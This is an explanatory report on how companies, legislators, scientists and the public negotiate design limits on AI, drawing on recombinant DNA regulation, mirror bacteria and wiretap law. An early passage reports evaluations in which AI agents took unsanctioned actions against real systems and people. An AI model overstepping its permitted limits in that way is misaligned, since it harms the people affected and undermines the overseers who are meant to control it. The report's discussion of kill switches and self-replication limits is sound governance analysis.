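# Negotiating limits on how AI systems are built: companies, governments, scientists and the public

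## What a limit on AI design is, and who bargains over it

A limit on AI design is a rule about how developers build an artificial intelligence system, or about what the system must be unable to do. Examples would be a law requiring every large AI model to have an off switch, or a company's promise never to train a model that can copy itself to other computers. Most existing rules on AI instead restrict what people may do with a system, or require the developer to test it and write up the results. Companies, legislators, scientists and members of the public have all tried to settle which design limits to set, and they disagree as much about who should write them and who should enforce them as about what they should contain.

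AI serves both beneficial and harmful ends, and people have bargained over such dual-use technologies before. Biologists bargained over recombinant DNA in the 1970s, telephone companies over wiretaps in the 1990s, and makers of synthetic DNA over the screening of orders. Bargaining over AI centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, explain that rule-makers look at the model itself because training fixes its capabilities and every product later built on it inherits them. They also cite tests in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two developers each published accounts of such actions in July 2026, and the Institute counted nineteen in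 ten evaluation runs.

### Design limits, use limits and process duties

The AI Assessment Framework of New South Wales, which the Australian state requires its own agencies to follow, includes an example of a design limit. It calls for limits on self-replication and for kill switches that work in real time. A system must have the switch no matter who runs it or for what purpose.

A use limit restricts what people may do with a system, whatever its design. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts the use of biometric data to sort people by their political opinions. A company may well have software that could do this, but the rule applies to the person who would use it that way.

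A process duty requires a developer to test, document, report or submit to audit, but leaves the design to the developer. Article 55 of the same Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The duty to test does not itself limit what the model can do. But a process duty can lead to a design limit through a capability threshold, which is a measured level of ability at which stricter rules begin to apply. If testing shows that a model has reached the threshold, the developer must add a safeguard or stop.

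A design limit can require a feature, forbid one, or cap a system's capability or the pace of development. California legislators wrote a requirement for a shutdown mechanism into a frontier AI bill. Some limits on chatbots for minors forbid certain behaviour altogether. One cap on pace would be the waiting period at issue in the 2026 dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human involvement.

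These limits differ in how easily an outsider can check them. An inspector can try an off switch. Showing that a model lacks a forbidden ability is harder, because a tester who fails to elicit the ability may not have found the right method. Checking whether a developer has hit a ceiling requires an agreed way to measure it. All of these limits depend heavily on monitorability, which is how well people or other systems can tell what a model is doing and why.

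### How rare binding design limits are

Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They left out the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models. They found 127 prohibitions that bear on general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 target a use, 24 a capability (what a system can do, regardless of who uses it), and 13 a harmful outcome.

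Bans on uses of AI outnumber bans on capabilities by less than four to one overall, but by roughly nine to one in binding law. About half of the use bans are legally binding, or roughly 45, compared with about a fifth of the capability bans, or about five. The capability bans are also concentrated in a few places, with ten in the United Arab Emirates, six in Australia and three in India. None of the 127 prohibitions includes a capability threshold at which it takes effect, so a developer who wanted to comply with a capability ban would have to guess what level of capability was prohibited.

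Schwab and colleagues observe that prohibitions are most common where existing criminal law or online-safety regulation could accommodate them, which helps explain the imbalance. A legislature that has a law on sexual images of children can extend it to AI-generated images without considering how an image model works. The twenty jurisdictions also have little power over developers, because they must govern foreign-built models that they can neither license nor tax. But a ban on a use can be enforced only after somebody has broken it, whereas a regulator can test for a capability before release.

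The count excludes military and national-security rules, and its proportions do not describe the world at large because the researchers chose jurisdictions for range. A capability ban is also narrower than a design limit, because a required feature such as an off switch need not appear as a prohibition. Even with a generous allowance for such requirements, binding limits on design would still be a small minority.

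### What each party brings and wants

Companies, legislators, scientific advisers and the public take part in most negotiations over such limits. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists more parties, including hardware suppliers, standard-setting bodies and international organisations, but the first four control most of what is needed to set a limit and keep it in place.

Companies know how they trained a model, what it did in internal tests, and how much money or performance they would lose by adding a proposed safeguard. They want freedom to compete, so they usually favor few limits, but they sometimes favor a limit that also restricts their rivals. Everyone else in the negotiation depends on what companies choose to disclose. This dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to serve their own interests.

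Legislators bring legal force, and they want votes. Only they can fine a company that never agreed to anything, but they answer to constituents who may care more about jobs or electricity bills than about how a model works inside. In a federal country, national and state legislators also compete with one another. A national legislature can offer companies pre-emption, which means that federal law overrides state law. Companies that would rather face one rule than fifty may accept a stricter national limit in return.

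Scientific advisers judge how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and whether a given limit would prevent it. They want rules that follow the evidence, and often they also want to protect their own freedom to do research. In AI their position is weaker than their reputation suggests, because they need access to the systems they are judging. Two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, examine frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with the developers. Schwab and colleagues cite evaluators who say that access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to do their work. Governments in eleven of the jurisdictions in the survey have set up their own testing bodies, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

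The public bears much of the risk of harm from AI and also uses the products. It wants protection without losing things it likes, and it can give or refuse consent, mostly through elections. Because it seldom takes part in negotiations directly, someone has to speak for it, and companies, governments and scientists all claim to do so.

### Why rivals may want a shared limit and still break it

Companies often say they would accept a limit if their competitors did. Even when this is true, the limit can still fail. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose either to keep to a shared limit ("hold back") or to ignore it ("race"). In each cell below, A's earnings come first and B's second.

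| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If firm A expects firm B to hold back, A earns 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If A expects B to race, A earns 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and earn 2 each when they could have earned 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that lobbies for a shared limit and later breaks it may therefore have sincerely wanted the limit.

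If an inspector catches a racing firm with probability *p* and fines it *F*, a firm that breaks the limit alone expects 4 − *pF*. Holding back is stable only if this is at most 3, so *pF* must be at least 1. If the inspector catches one breach in four (*p* = 0.25), the fine must be at least 4, which equals the firm's whole payoff from breaking the limit alone. If the inspector catches half of them, a fine of 2 is enough. Weak detection therefore requires very heavy fines, but legislatures tend to cap fines. In the twenty-jurisdiction survey, 56 per cent of the prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach, which could leave *p* close to zero.

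An agreement is "stable" here if neither firm gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. Ending a race already under way takes a larger fine than keeping such an agreement in place. With *p* = 0.25 and *F* = 4, two racing firms each expect 2 − 1 = 1, while a firm that stopped on its own would get 0. The expected fine has to reach 2 (a fine of 8 at the same rate of detection) before racing loses its advantage whatever the rival does.

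The result changes if each firm also fears winning the race alone, for example because it would then release a system it could not control. If winning alone lowers a firm's payoff by *C*, the lone racer expects 4 − *C* − *pF*, and holding back is stable if *C* + *pF* is at least 1. When *C* alone is at least 1, the agreement is stable without a fine.

But the fear of losing is still there. A firm that believes its rival is racing gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, exactly as before. Let *C* be 2 and leave out the fine. Racing now brings 2 whatever the rival does, while holding back brings 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it does not. A firm that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at *q* expects 3*q* from holding back, so it will hold back only if *q* is at least two thirds. Frightened firms, in other words, mainly need good evidence about each other. Inspection does more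 for them than punishment. (If they dreaded the joint race as well, so much that its value fell from 2 to below zero, each would hold back regardless.)

The numbers are invented, and in reality there are more than two developers, who deal with each other repeatedly and so have other ways to punish a cheat. More seriously, the table leaves out harm to the public. Two firms may agree on a limit that raises their own earnings from 2 to 3 and does nothing for anybody else, and to outsiders such an agreement looks much like a cartel. This is a reason to include other parties in the negotiations even when the companies agree among themselves.

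### Four forms of agreement

The lightest form of limit is the voluntary pledge, a company's public promise that no law enforces. A company that breaks its pledge risks only embarrassment if it is caught. Companies can make pledges quickly, but each pledge binds only the company that made it. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

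Under co-regulation, a law sets the goal and the parties draft the detailed rules under official supervision. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example. The AI Act sets the duties, and providers may rely on the code to show that they comply. The drafters can write more technical rules than a parliament could and revise them faster, but these detailed rules bind only the companies that sign.

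A statute applies to everyone, including firms that left the negotiations, and courts enforce it. But statutes are slow to pass and easy to block. Brazil's AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, and Chile's since 2024.

Negotiated rulemaking is a US procedure in which an agency, firms and affected groups try to agree on the text of a regulation before the agency proposes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes participants weighing their priorities and making trade-offs until they have a draft they can all accept. The final regulation has the force of law, but the people it binds have helped write it. This seems like a natural way to set limits on AI design, and researchers have measured whether it works.

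### Negotiated rulemaking and its record

Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, the head of an agency first decides whether a subject suits negotiation. The subject should involve a limited number of identifiable interests, with a reasonable likelihood that their representatives will bargain in good faith and reach agreement within a fixed time. The agency then publishes a notice that names the subject, the interests and the people it proposes to seat. Anyone can comment or apply for a seat within 30 days. The committee has at most 25 members unless the agency finds that it needs more, and one member is an official with authority to speak for the agency. A neutral mediator may chair the committee.

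The committee meets in public and seeks consensus, which means unanimity unless the members unanimously agree to a less strict definition. If they reach consensus, they send the agency a draft rule with a report, and the agency is expected to base its own proposal on the draft. The agency then follows the ordinary procedure of publishing the proposal, taking public comments and issuing a final rule. Anyone with standing can still sue, and the courts owe a negotiated rule no more deference than any other.

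Agencies had tried the method before the Act. In February 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would negotiate a performance standard for new residential wood stoves. The standard limited the design of an ordinary product by allowing makers to sell only stoves that burned cleanly enough. The final rule came out in February 1988, 749 days later. As part of the bargain, every party except the EPA promised not to challenge the final rule in court so long as it matched what the committee had recommended. William Funk, writing about the stove standards in 1987, argued that this sort of negotiation tends to subvert an agency's search for the public interest, because the agency ends up looking for terms that the parties will accept.

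Supporters mainly promised that negotiation would save time and prevent lawsuits. Coglianese (1997) tested both promises in *Assessing Consensus*. He found 67 negotiated rulemakings announced between 1983 and 1996. Agencies had abandoned 13 of them, 19 were still pending, and 35 had led to final rules. Those 35 made up 0.07 per cent of all final rules in that period.

The evidence that negotiation saves time came from an earlier study of four negotiated EPA rules, which had taken 778 days on average, compared with 1,108 for the agency's more substantial rules in general. Coglianese looked at all twelve negotiated rules that the EPA had completed and found an average of 1,013 days, which reduced the saving from eleven months to about three. When he added three unfinished negotiations and assumed, generously, that they had all ended in December 1996, the average rose to 1,129 days, which eliminated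 the saving. He counted only from the public notice, so his figures leave out the preparatory work that precedes a negotiation.

The figures on lawsuits are worse. Coglianese found that six of the twelve negotiated rules had led to court challenges. By his count, opponents challenged only 26 per cent of all the rules that the EPA issued from 1987 to 1991, and 35 per cent of its significant rules under two major statutes from 1980 to 1991. Advocates often said that 80 per cent of EPA rules ended up in court, but Coglianese traced this number to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it.

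One of his cases shows how that can happen. The EPA negotiated its rule on cleaner petrol with representatives of the car, oil and renewable-fuel industries and of environmental groups, and one press report called the deal nearly litigation-proof. Within ten days of the final rule, the American Petroleum Institute, which had sat on the committee, and Texaco both sued over the agency's plan to publish data about individual refiners. Then the tank-truck operators sued. The rule made them liable for the fuel they carried, but nobody had represented them in the talks. A negotiation can't settle disputes with people who weren't part of it or over points that nobody raised.

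Philip Harter, whose 1982 report had launched the idea, answered that the study was flawed. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports his objections. Harter said that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates for some rules and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one, and that a correct calculation showed a time saving of about 32 per cent. He also said that none of the rules challenged in court reflected the consensus the participants had proposed, so the suits may have been provoked by the agency's departures from the deal or by other parts of the rule. Coglianese had already pointed to outsiders who sued over terms the negotiators found acceptable. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) replied that Harter had no credible evidence that negotiation produces better rules. The sample had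 only twelve rules, so reclassifying two or three would change either result substantially. Coglianese's count gives little support to the large savings that advocates had promised, but there are too few cases to conclude that negotiation causes lawsuits.

Freeman and Langbein think that negotiation delivers legitimacy, which they define as the acceptability of a rule to those who took part in making it, and that the whole quarrel is about the wrong thing. They draw on interviews with more than a hundred participants in eight EPA negotiations. Participants gave an average overall rating of 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and two thirds believed that they had had a major or moderate effect on the outcome. In a second round of interviews, people who had negotiated rules were more satisfied than people who had gone through the ordinary procedure.

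This is decent evidence that participants like to take part, but it is somewhat weaker because Langbein co-wrote the interview study that the article defends and the EPA supported the research. Coglianese, who saw a draft of the second round, noted that 85 per cent of negotiators and 76 per cent of the others thought the benefits of participation at least equalled the costs, but the difference was not statistically significant. The definition also leaves out everybody who did not take part.

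The same interviews suggest that some groups are better equipped than others for a technical negotiation. When the researchers asked what information people had lacked, 70 per cent of the answers from business were that they had all they needed. No environmental representative gave that answer. Environmental groups were also more likely than businesses to find it hard to decide whether to join (42 per cent against 23 per cent), and small groups bore disproportionate costs. Freeman and Langbein reply that these disadvantages did not seem to give other parties undue influence over the outcome, and that business also does well under the ordinary procedure.

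An AI negotiation would start from a greater imbalance, because an environmental group can buy a wood stove and measure the smoke, but outside testers can examine an unreleased frontier model only on the developer's terms. The Act's criterion of a limited number of identifiable interests would also be a problem. Frontier models have few developers, but a dangerous one could harm far more people than would fit into 25 seats.

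## Recombinant DNA: scientists, a city council and Congress, 1974–1982

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists in California learned to cut DNA with an enzyme, splice in a foreign gene and put the result into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a gut bacterium that then copied the foreign gene whenever it divided. They hoped to study genes one at a time and to make drugs such as insulin. They also worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people, and nobody knew how likely that was. From 1974 to 1982, scientists, a city council and Congress argued over limits on the research. One resulting rule limited the design of the organism itself, by requiring researchers to use a bacterium that could not survive outside the laboratory for riskier experiments.

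### The voluntary halt of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg put the experiment off. In 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier way to splice DNA, which he had developed with Stanley Cohen. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

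*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Berg and six colleagues met for a day in April 1974 and decided to ask scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass to one another. The group made the request in a letter published that July, in which they also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975. Fredrickson was involved in much of this story himself, as director of the NIH from 1975 to 1981.

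The letter took some bargaining. Cohen learned that no plasmid specialist had been at the April meeting, feared that the restrictions would fall on his field, and threatened to publish a rival letter. Berg invited him to sign, then invited Boyer and others, bringing the number of signatories to eleven.

No law required anyone to stop, but according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), everybody did. Each laboratory had an incentive to race, but the halt held partly because it was short, since everyone expected the meeting to settle what came next. Funders also helped, and in France the body that reviewed research grants imposed the same halt that summer. Probably the most important reason was that biologists get credit for a discovery only by publishing it. Anyone who broke the halt would have had to reveal it in print to get that credit, so detection was almost certain. By contrast,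 a company that trains an AI model in breach of an agreement can sell the product without explaining how it made it.

### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 scientists met for three and a half days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the participants. Nearly all of them were molecular biologists, and nobody attended on behalf of an organisation. Sixteen journalists were admitted on condition that they filed nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that if the participants could not reach consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

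The participants were divided by specialism, and each group suspected that outsiders would restrict its work. The plasmid panel proposed a long scheme that sorted experiments by hazard. The animal-virus panel wrote two pages and thought that existing rules for tumour viruses would be enough for most experiments. One of its members, Andrew Lewis, wrote a minority report asking that work with animal-virus DNA wait for safer carriers. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the halt to end without the plasmid panel's proposed restrictions.

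Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, made a deal easier by pressing for biological containment, which means altering an organism so that it cannot survive or pass on its DNA if it gets out. He proposed adding this to physical containment, which had dominated the discussion and means keeping the organism inside a room with filters, cabinets and careful habits. High-security laboratories were scarce, and many researchers might have to wait for one. With a weakened organism, they might get back to work sooner in a more ordinary room. A group of specialists in lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, stayed up that night and designed a safer version on paper by morning. A day later the virus panel, including Lewis, endorsed both kinds of containment.

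On the third evening a group of lawyers explained how negligence law and workers' compensation would apply if somebody got hurt. One suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the research. Fredrickson thinks this persuaded the scientists to unite and finish the job themselves.

The organisers wrote a statement overnight and presented it to the meeting on the last morning. It allowed most work to resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk, and advised against some experiments entirely. When Berg called the final vote, Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against, but the vote slightly overstated support. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections who thought far too few people at the meeting had experience with dangerous germs, voted in favour because he had not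 had time to consider all the issues.

### How the guidelines matched experiments to containment

The day after the conference, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, with separate scales for physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest viruses. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12. EK2 required a strain so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals and people to confirm that the strain met this limit.

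The guidelines then assigned each class of experiment a minimum level on both scales. Inserting random fragments of mouse DNA, for example, required P3 and EK2. Random fragments of monkey or human DNA, which seemed more likely to contain viruses that infect people, required either a more secure laboratory (P4 with EK2) or a weaker bacterium (P3 with EK3). A few experiments, such as cloning the genes for potent toxins, were prohibited whatever the precautions.

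Under the definitions used for AI, physical containment is mostly a use limit, because it governs where and how people handle the organism. EK2 is a design limit with a numerical threshold. Someone building a strain knew how weak it had to be and could test whether it met that standard. An AI developer can't do this with any of the 127 prohibitions in the twenty-jurisdiction survey.

The guidelines were never law, but a federal agency could enforce them on researchers it funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). NIH (1976) applied them to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and only expected others to follow them. Federal agencies on a joint committee later agreed to require compliance from everyone they funded.

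### A bacterium built to die

When the guidelines came out, researchers badly needed an EK2 strain. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported that Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, had proposed one at Asilomar and volunteered to build it. He called the strain χ1776 (chi-1776) and applied for a patent on it in 1976, so the work took less than two years.

Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, describes a series of failures. His main idea was to make the bacterium depend on diaminopimelic acid, or DAP, a building block of its cell wall that *E. coli* normally makes for itself. Without DAP, a growing cell cannot build a sound wall and bursts. Curtiss introduced a mutation that should have created this dependence, but the bacterium grew even when it was not given DAP. It also survived passage through the intestines of rats. At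 first he suspected that the mutation was leaky, so that the cells still made a little DAP, and that it could reverse.

He therefore added a second defect, a deletion, which removes a stretch of DNA and so cannot mutate back. The new strain still survived without DAP under some conditions, helped by a slimy coating of colanic acid that the earlier strain could also make. Another deletion removed the coating and also made the cells very sensitive to ultraviolet light. The bacterium now died without DAP in the laboratory, but it still survived in the rats. Curtiss next removed some of the strain's other nutritional requirements, because a cell bursts only if it tries to grow, and a cell short of several nutrients at once may not grow. Finally, he made the strain dependent on thymine or thymidine, ingredients for DNA. The finished version also had defects in its outer membrane that left it vulnerable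 to bile and detergents, so that it would die in an intestine or a sewer.

Other changes made it harder for the bacterium to pass its DNA to healthier relatives. It resisted several viruses that carry genes from one bacterium to another, and it mated poorly. Curtiss also made it resistant to nalidixic acid, an antibiotic that kills most bacteria found in nature, so that anyone looking for escaped cells could treat a sample with the drug and see what survived.

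Curtiss used several defects because any single one can fail. Between one cell in ten million and one in a billion regained resistance to bile. A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion cells, so even at the lower rate about a thousand would be resistant. If survival also required a second, independent reversal at the same rate, only about one such litre in a million would be expected to contain a survivor. The calculation fails if one accident can undo both defects, or if the surroundings supply the missing nutrient, so Curtiss also tested the strains in rats.

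Curtiss needed the NIH to certify his strain. Scientists had to send the agency survival and transfer data, which its advisory committee examined before the agency certified a particular combination of host and carrier. The guidelines kept this procedure for decades, and *Biological Containment*, an appendix to the 2002 edition, still has a section on the data that applicants must submit.

χ1776 worked as Curtiss had designed it to. *Safety by design*, a review of biological safeguards, reports that it could not colonise the guts of mammals even when no other microbes were there to compete. Alexander, Alexander and Curtiss (1980), in *Bactericidal activity of human serum against Escherichia coli chi1776*, found that blood serum from both healthy and sick people killed it readily. The result was useful for laboratories near hospitals, but it was not fully independent, since Curtiss had invented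 the strain. Some industrial users also adopted χ1776. But it died so easily that it was hard to work with, and once the NIH had relaxed the rules, researchers had little reason to keep using it and eventually went back to hardier strains. Many laboratory bacteria and yeasts still depend, as χ1776 did, on nutrients that they cannot make.

### The Cambridge hearings and the lay review board

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting with Harvard, called a public hearing for the evening of 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Science for the People, an activist group whose members included several molecular biologists, had distributed flyers warning of dangerous new bacteria. Scientists from Harvard, MIT and the NIH explained the research to a packed city hall until one in the morning.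 Science for the People's *Current Opinion* records that at a second meeting the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work and for a board to study the hazards.

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board's members and explained his reasoning in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had suggested a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a panel of biologists, but the dispute was among biologists, and he doubted he could find any without a fixed opinion. He also thought scientists had an interest in being allowed to do the experiments. So he picked residents. His letter names eight, none of them a research biologist. They included the city's health commissioner, an infectious-disease doctor, a public health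 nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, a community volunteer, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor who later chaired the board. Organisers of lay panels on AI face much the same choice among a mix of partisans and neutrals, a panel of specialists, and residents from outside the field.

The members met twice a week for about four months. They visited laboratories, questioned scientists, and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Harvard Nobel laureate who opposed the research. Cambridge Day compares the procedure to a jury hearing both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They could also hire consultants and ask for the universities' building plans.

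The board decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Cambridge Day's account suggests that the scientists in favour presented the more polished case, so the lay board may simply have been won over by skilled advocates. But according to The Harvard Crimson, both Wald and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist on the other side, praised the board's work. Praise from a losing party is better evidence of a fair process than participants' satisfaction, which was most of the evidence researchers had about negotiated rulemaking.

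On 7 February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined a 9–0 vote for the board's rules, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported the next day. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA work in the city, whoever paid for it, and added some conditions:

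- All P3 experiments needed at least an EK2 organism. A laboratory could no longer rely on a good room to make up for an ordinary bacterium.
- Nobody could do experiments that the NIH rated as more hazardous than P3 with EK2.
- Laboratories had to test their new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to monitor whether the bacteria were living in their workers' intestines.
- Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the technical staff and one from the community, and a new city committee would review proposals and inspect sites.

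A panel with no research biologists made the design limit stricter. The fine of $200 a day would have been small for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close a laboratory.

### Congress, private firms and the end of most restrictions

Other towns, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and Berkeley, held their own debates, and members of Congress began to draft federal law. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) counts sixteen bills by 1978. A proposal from Representative Richard Ottinger would have punished violations of the NIH guidelines with prison and fines of up to $50,000. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission of eleven members, most of them non-scientists, to regulate and license laboratories. Its rules would have covered companies, and the NIH, which funded the research, would no longer have set them.

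The bills failed partly because scientists fought them. Berg, who had first raised the alarm, travelled the country arguing against hasty local rules, and told Congress that political control over the content and methods of research would stifle it. The evidence was also changing. At a conference in Falmouth in 1977, specialists concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut germ. By February 1978 Berg counted more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA with no sign of harm. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill.

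A company that took no federal money had no legal duty to follow the NIH guidelines, but many submitted their plans to the NIH for approval anyway. They had practical reasons, since a firm that ignored the accepted standard would have been in a poor position if an accident led to a lawsuit or revived the bills in Congress. In Cambridge, however, companies had to comply. When firms there began planning to manufacture with recombinant DNA, the council recalled its review board to study the question (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980). In 1981 the council extended its rules. Councillor Sandra Graham said in The Harvard Crimson that industry could not be left to regulate itself. The amended ordinance is still in force, and the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) keeps the city committee under a new name.

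The public also gained seats at the national level. When the government approved the first big revision of the guidelines in December 1978, it enlarged the NIH advisory committee to 25 members and added people from fields such as law, ethics and public health. The rules were still loosened, although the new members may have made the arguments harder. In September 1979 the committee voted, with a minority opposed, to move most experiments in the K-12 strain of E. coli down to P1 and EK1, the lowest levels of physical and biological containment. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the containment required for nearly all experiments to the lowest level.

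In July 1982, the Congressional Research Service still described the guidelines as a condition that agencies could enforce. Most of the restrictions had gone by then, but the system for reviewing experiments remained. *Distillations* says the guidelines became non-mandatory in 1981, which seems to be wrong, or at least too strong.

### Did the scientists govern themselves?

Berg had doubts at the time about Asilomar, which people often cite as proof that scientists can regulate a dangerous technology on their own. When asked on television in March 1977 whether he regretted raising the alarm, he avoided the question, and he described the aftermath to a senator as a nightmare. In old age he was prouder of Asilomar, admitting that he and his colleagues had been amateurs who bungled things but saying he thought they had built something that lasted. Baltimore thought things would have been much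 worse if they had done nothing.

The critics object first to who attended the conference. Science for the People sent an open letter to the conference saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone, and asking for the halt to continue until the public had a say. Participants did not formally discuss the letter. Grace notes that the organisers explicitly excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people, leaving only the danger of infection. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, also criticised how the organisers chose participants, reached decisions and handled dissent. He suggested inviting specialists in infectious disease and groups concerned with workers' health, although he conceded that the organisers might have lost control of the issues at a wider meeting.

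The narrow agenda made a deal possible. The scientists barely agreed on containment levels in three and a half days, and would almost certainly not have agreed on human genetic engineering. But the excluded questions came up again in Cambridge and in Congress, where people were angrier because they had not been consulted. Leaving people out only postponed the dispute, as it did with the tank-truck operators in the petrol negotiation. Excluding infectious-disease specialists is harder to defend, even on the organisers' own terms, because these specialists knew more about the hazard under discussion than most of the people voting on it.

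Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that the biologists' self-policing was a small part of a public process. This is fair for the period after 1975, but it understates the importance of the moratorium, which scientists organised and kept without help from any city council. They also invented the containment scheme that everyone else adopted. But they had no authority over anyone who had not agreed to these limits. For that they depended on NIH funding and, in Cambridge, on a city ordinance.

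Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, though scientists had greatly feared that local politicians would stifle the research. In *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), Scheffler argues that local regulation enabled the industry to operate there. A plausible reason is that a firm with a permit and known rules can build a laboratory without worrying that the council will ban it next year. It is hard to say how much the ordinance contributed, since Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, and Genentech, the most famous of the early firms, grew up in California. But the case clearly refutes the prediction that strict local rules would drive the research away.

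The epidemics feared at the time of Asilomar never came. Fredrickson argues that this should not count for or against decisions made in ignorance. Their absence also means that nobody knows whether the limits would have held against a real danger, or against a strong commercial reason to break them.

AI researchers met at the same site in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, gathered them at Asilomar to agree on 23 principles. One called for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve themselves recursively. The meeting shared the main weakness of the 1975 one, since the organisers chose who came and the public did not take part. It also lacked the 1975 meeting's main strength, which was that its statement became a condition of federal grants within a day. No funder or regulator was ready to impose the AI principles, and the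 companies building the largest models did not depend on government grants.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists writing in the journal *Science* called for another limit of this kind. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the group thought it would take at least another decade. Some of its members had been working towards mirror cells.

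They feared that immune systems would fail to recognise such a bacterium, because the proteins that detect and break down microbes fit molecules of the usual handedness. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria would probably be unable to infect it for the same reason. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group therefore asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe, and asked funders not to pay for the attempt.

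This is a stricter design limit than EK2. Curtiss made a risky organism acceptable by crippling it, but a built-in weakness is less reassuring here, because someone could try to repair a crippled mirror bacterium, and a single success might be irreversible. Scientists are also giving up less than they did when Berg and his colleagues called their halt. Scientists then could already do the experiments and were eager to start, whereas few careers or companies yet depend on building a mirror cell. This makes the limit easier to agree to now than it would be in ten years.

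## Telephone networks and encryption: wiretap rules agreed and refused, 1992–2000

In the early 1990s the US government tried twice to get companies to build police access into communications equipment. It asked Congress to make telephone companies keep their networks open to wiretaps. It also designed an encryption chip, Clipper, that would leave copies of users' keys with federal agencies. Both proposals limited design by requiring a feature. Unlike mirror bacteria, telephones and encryption were already on sale, so companies stood to lose money as soon as a limit took effect. Congress passed the wiretap law in 1994, and it is still in force. The government began to back away from the chip the same year.

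### Why the FBI asked for a law

US law separates two kinds of telephone surveillance. To listen to a conversation, police need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to suspect a crime on a set list and ordinary methods have failed or look hopeless. To record just the numbers a person dials, using a device called a pen register, police still need a court order, but an officer only has to certify that the information is relevant to an investigation.

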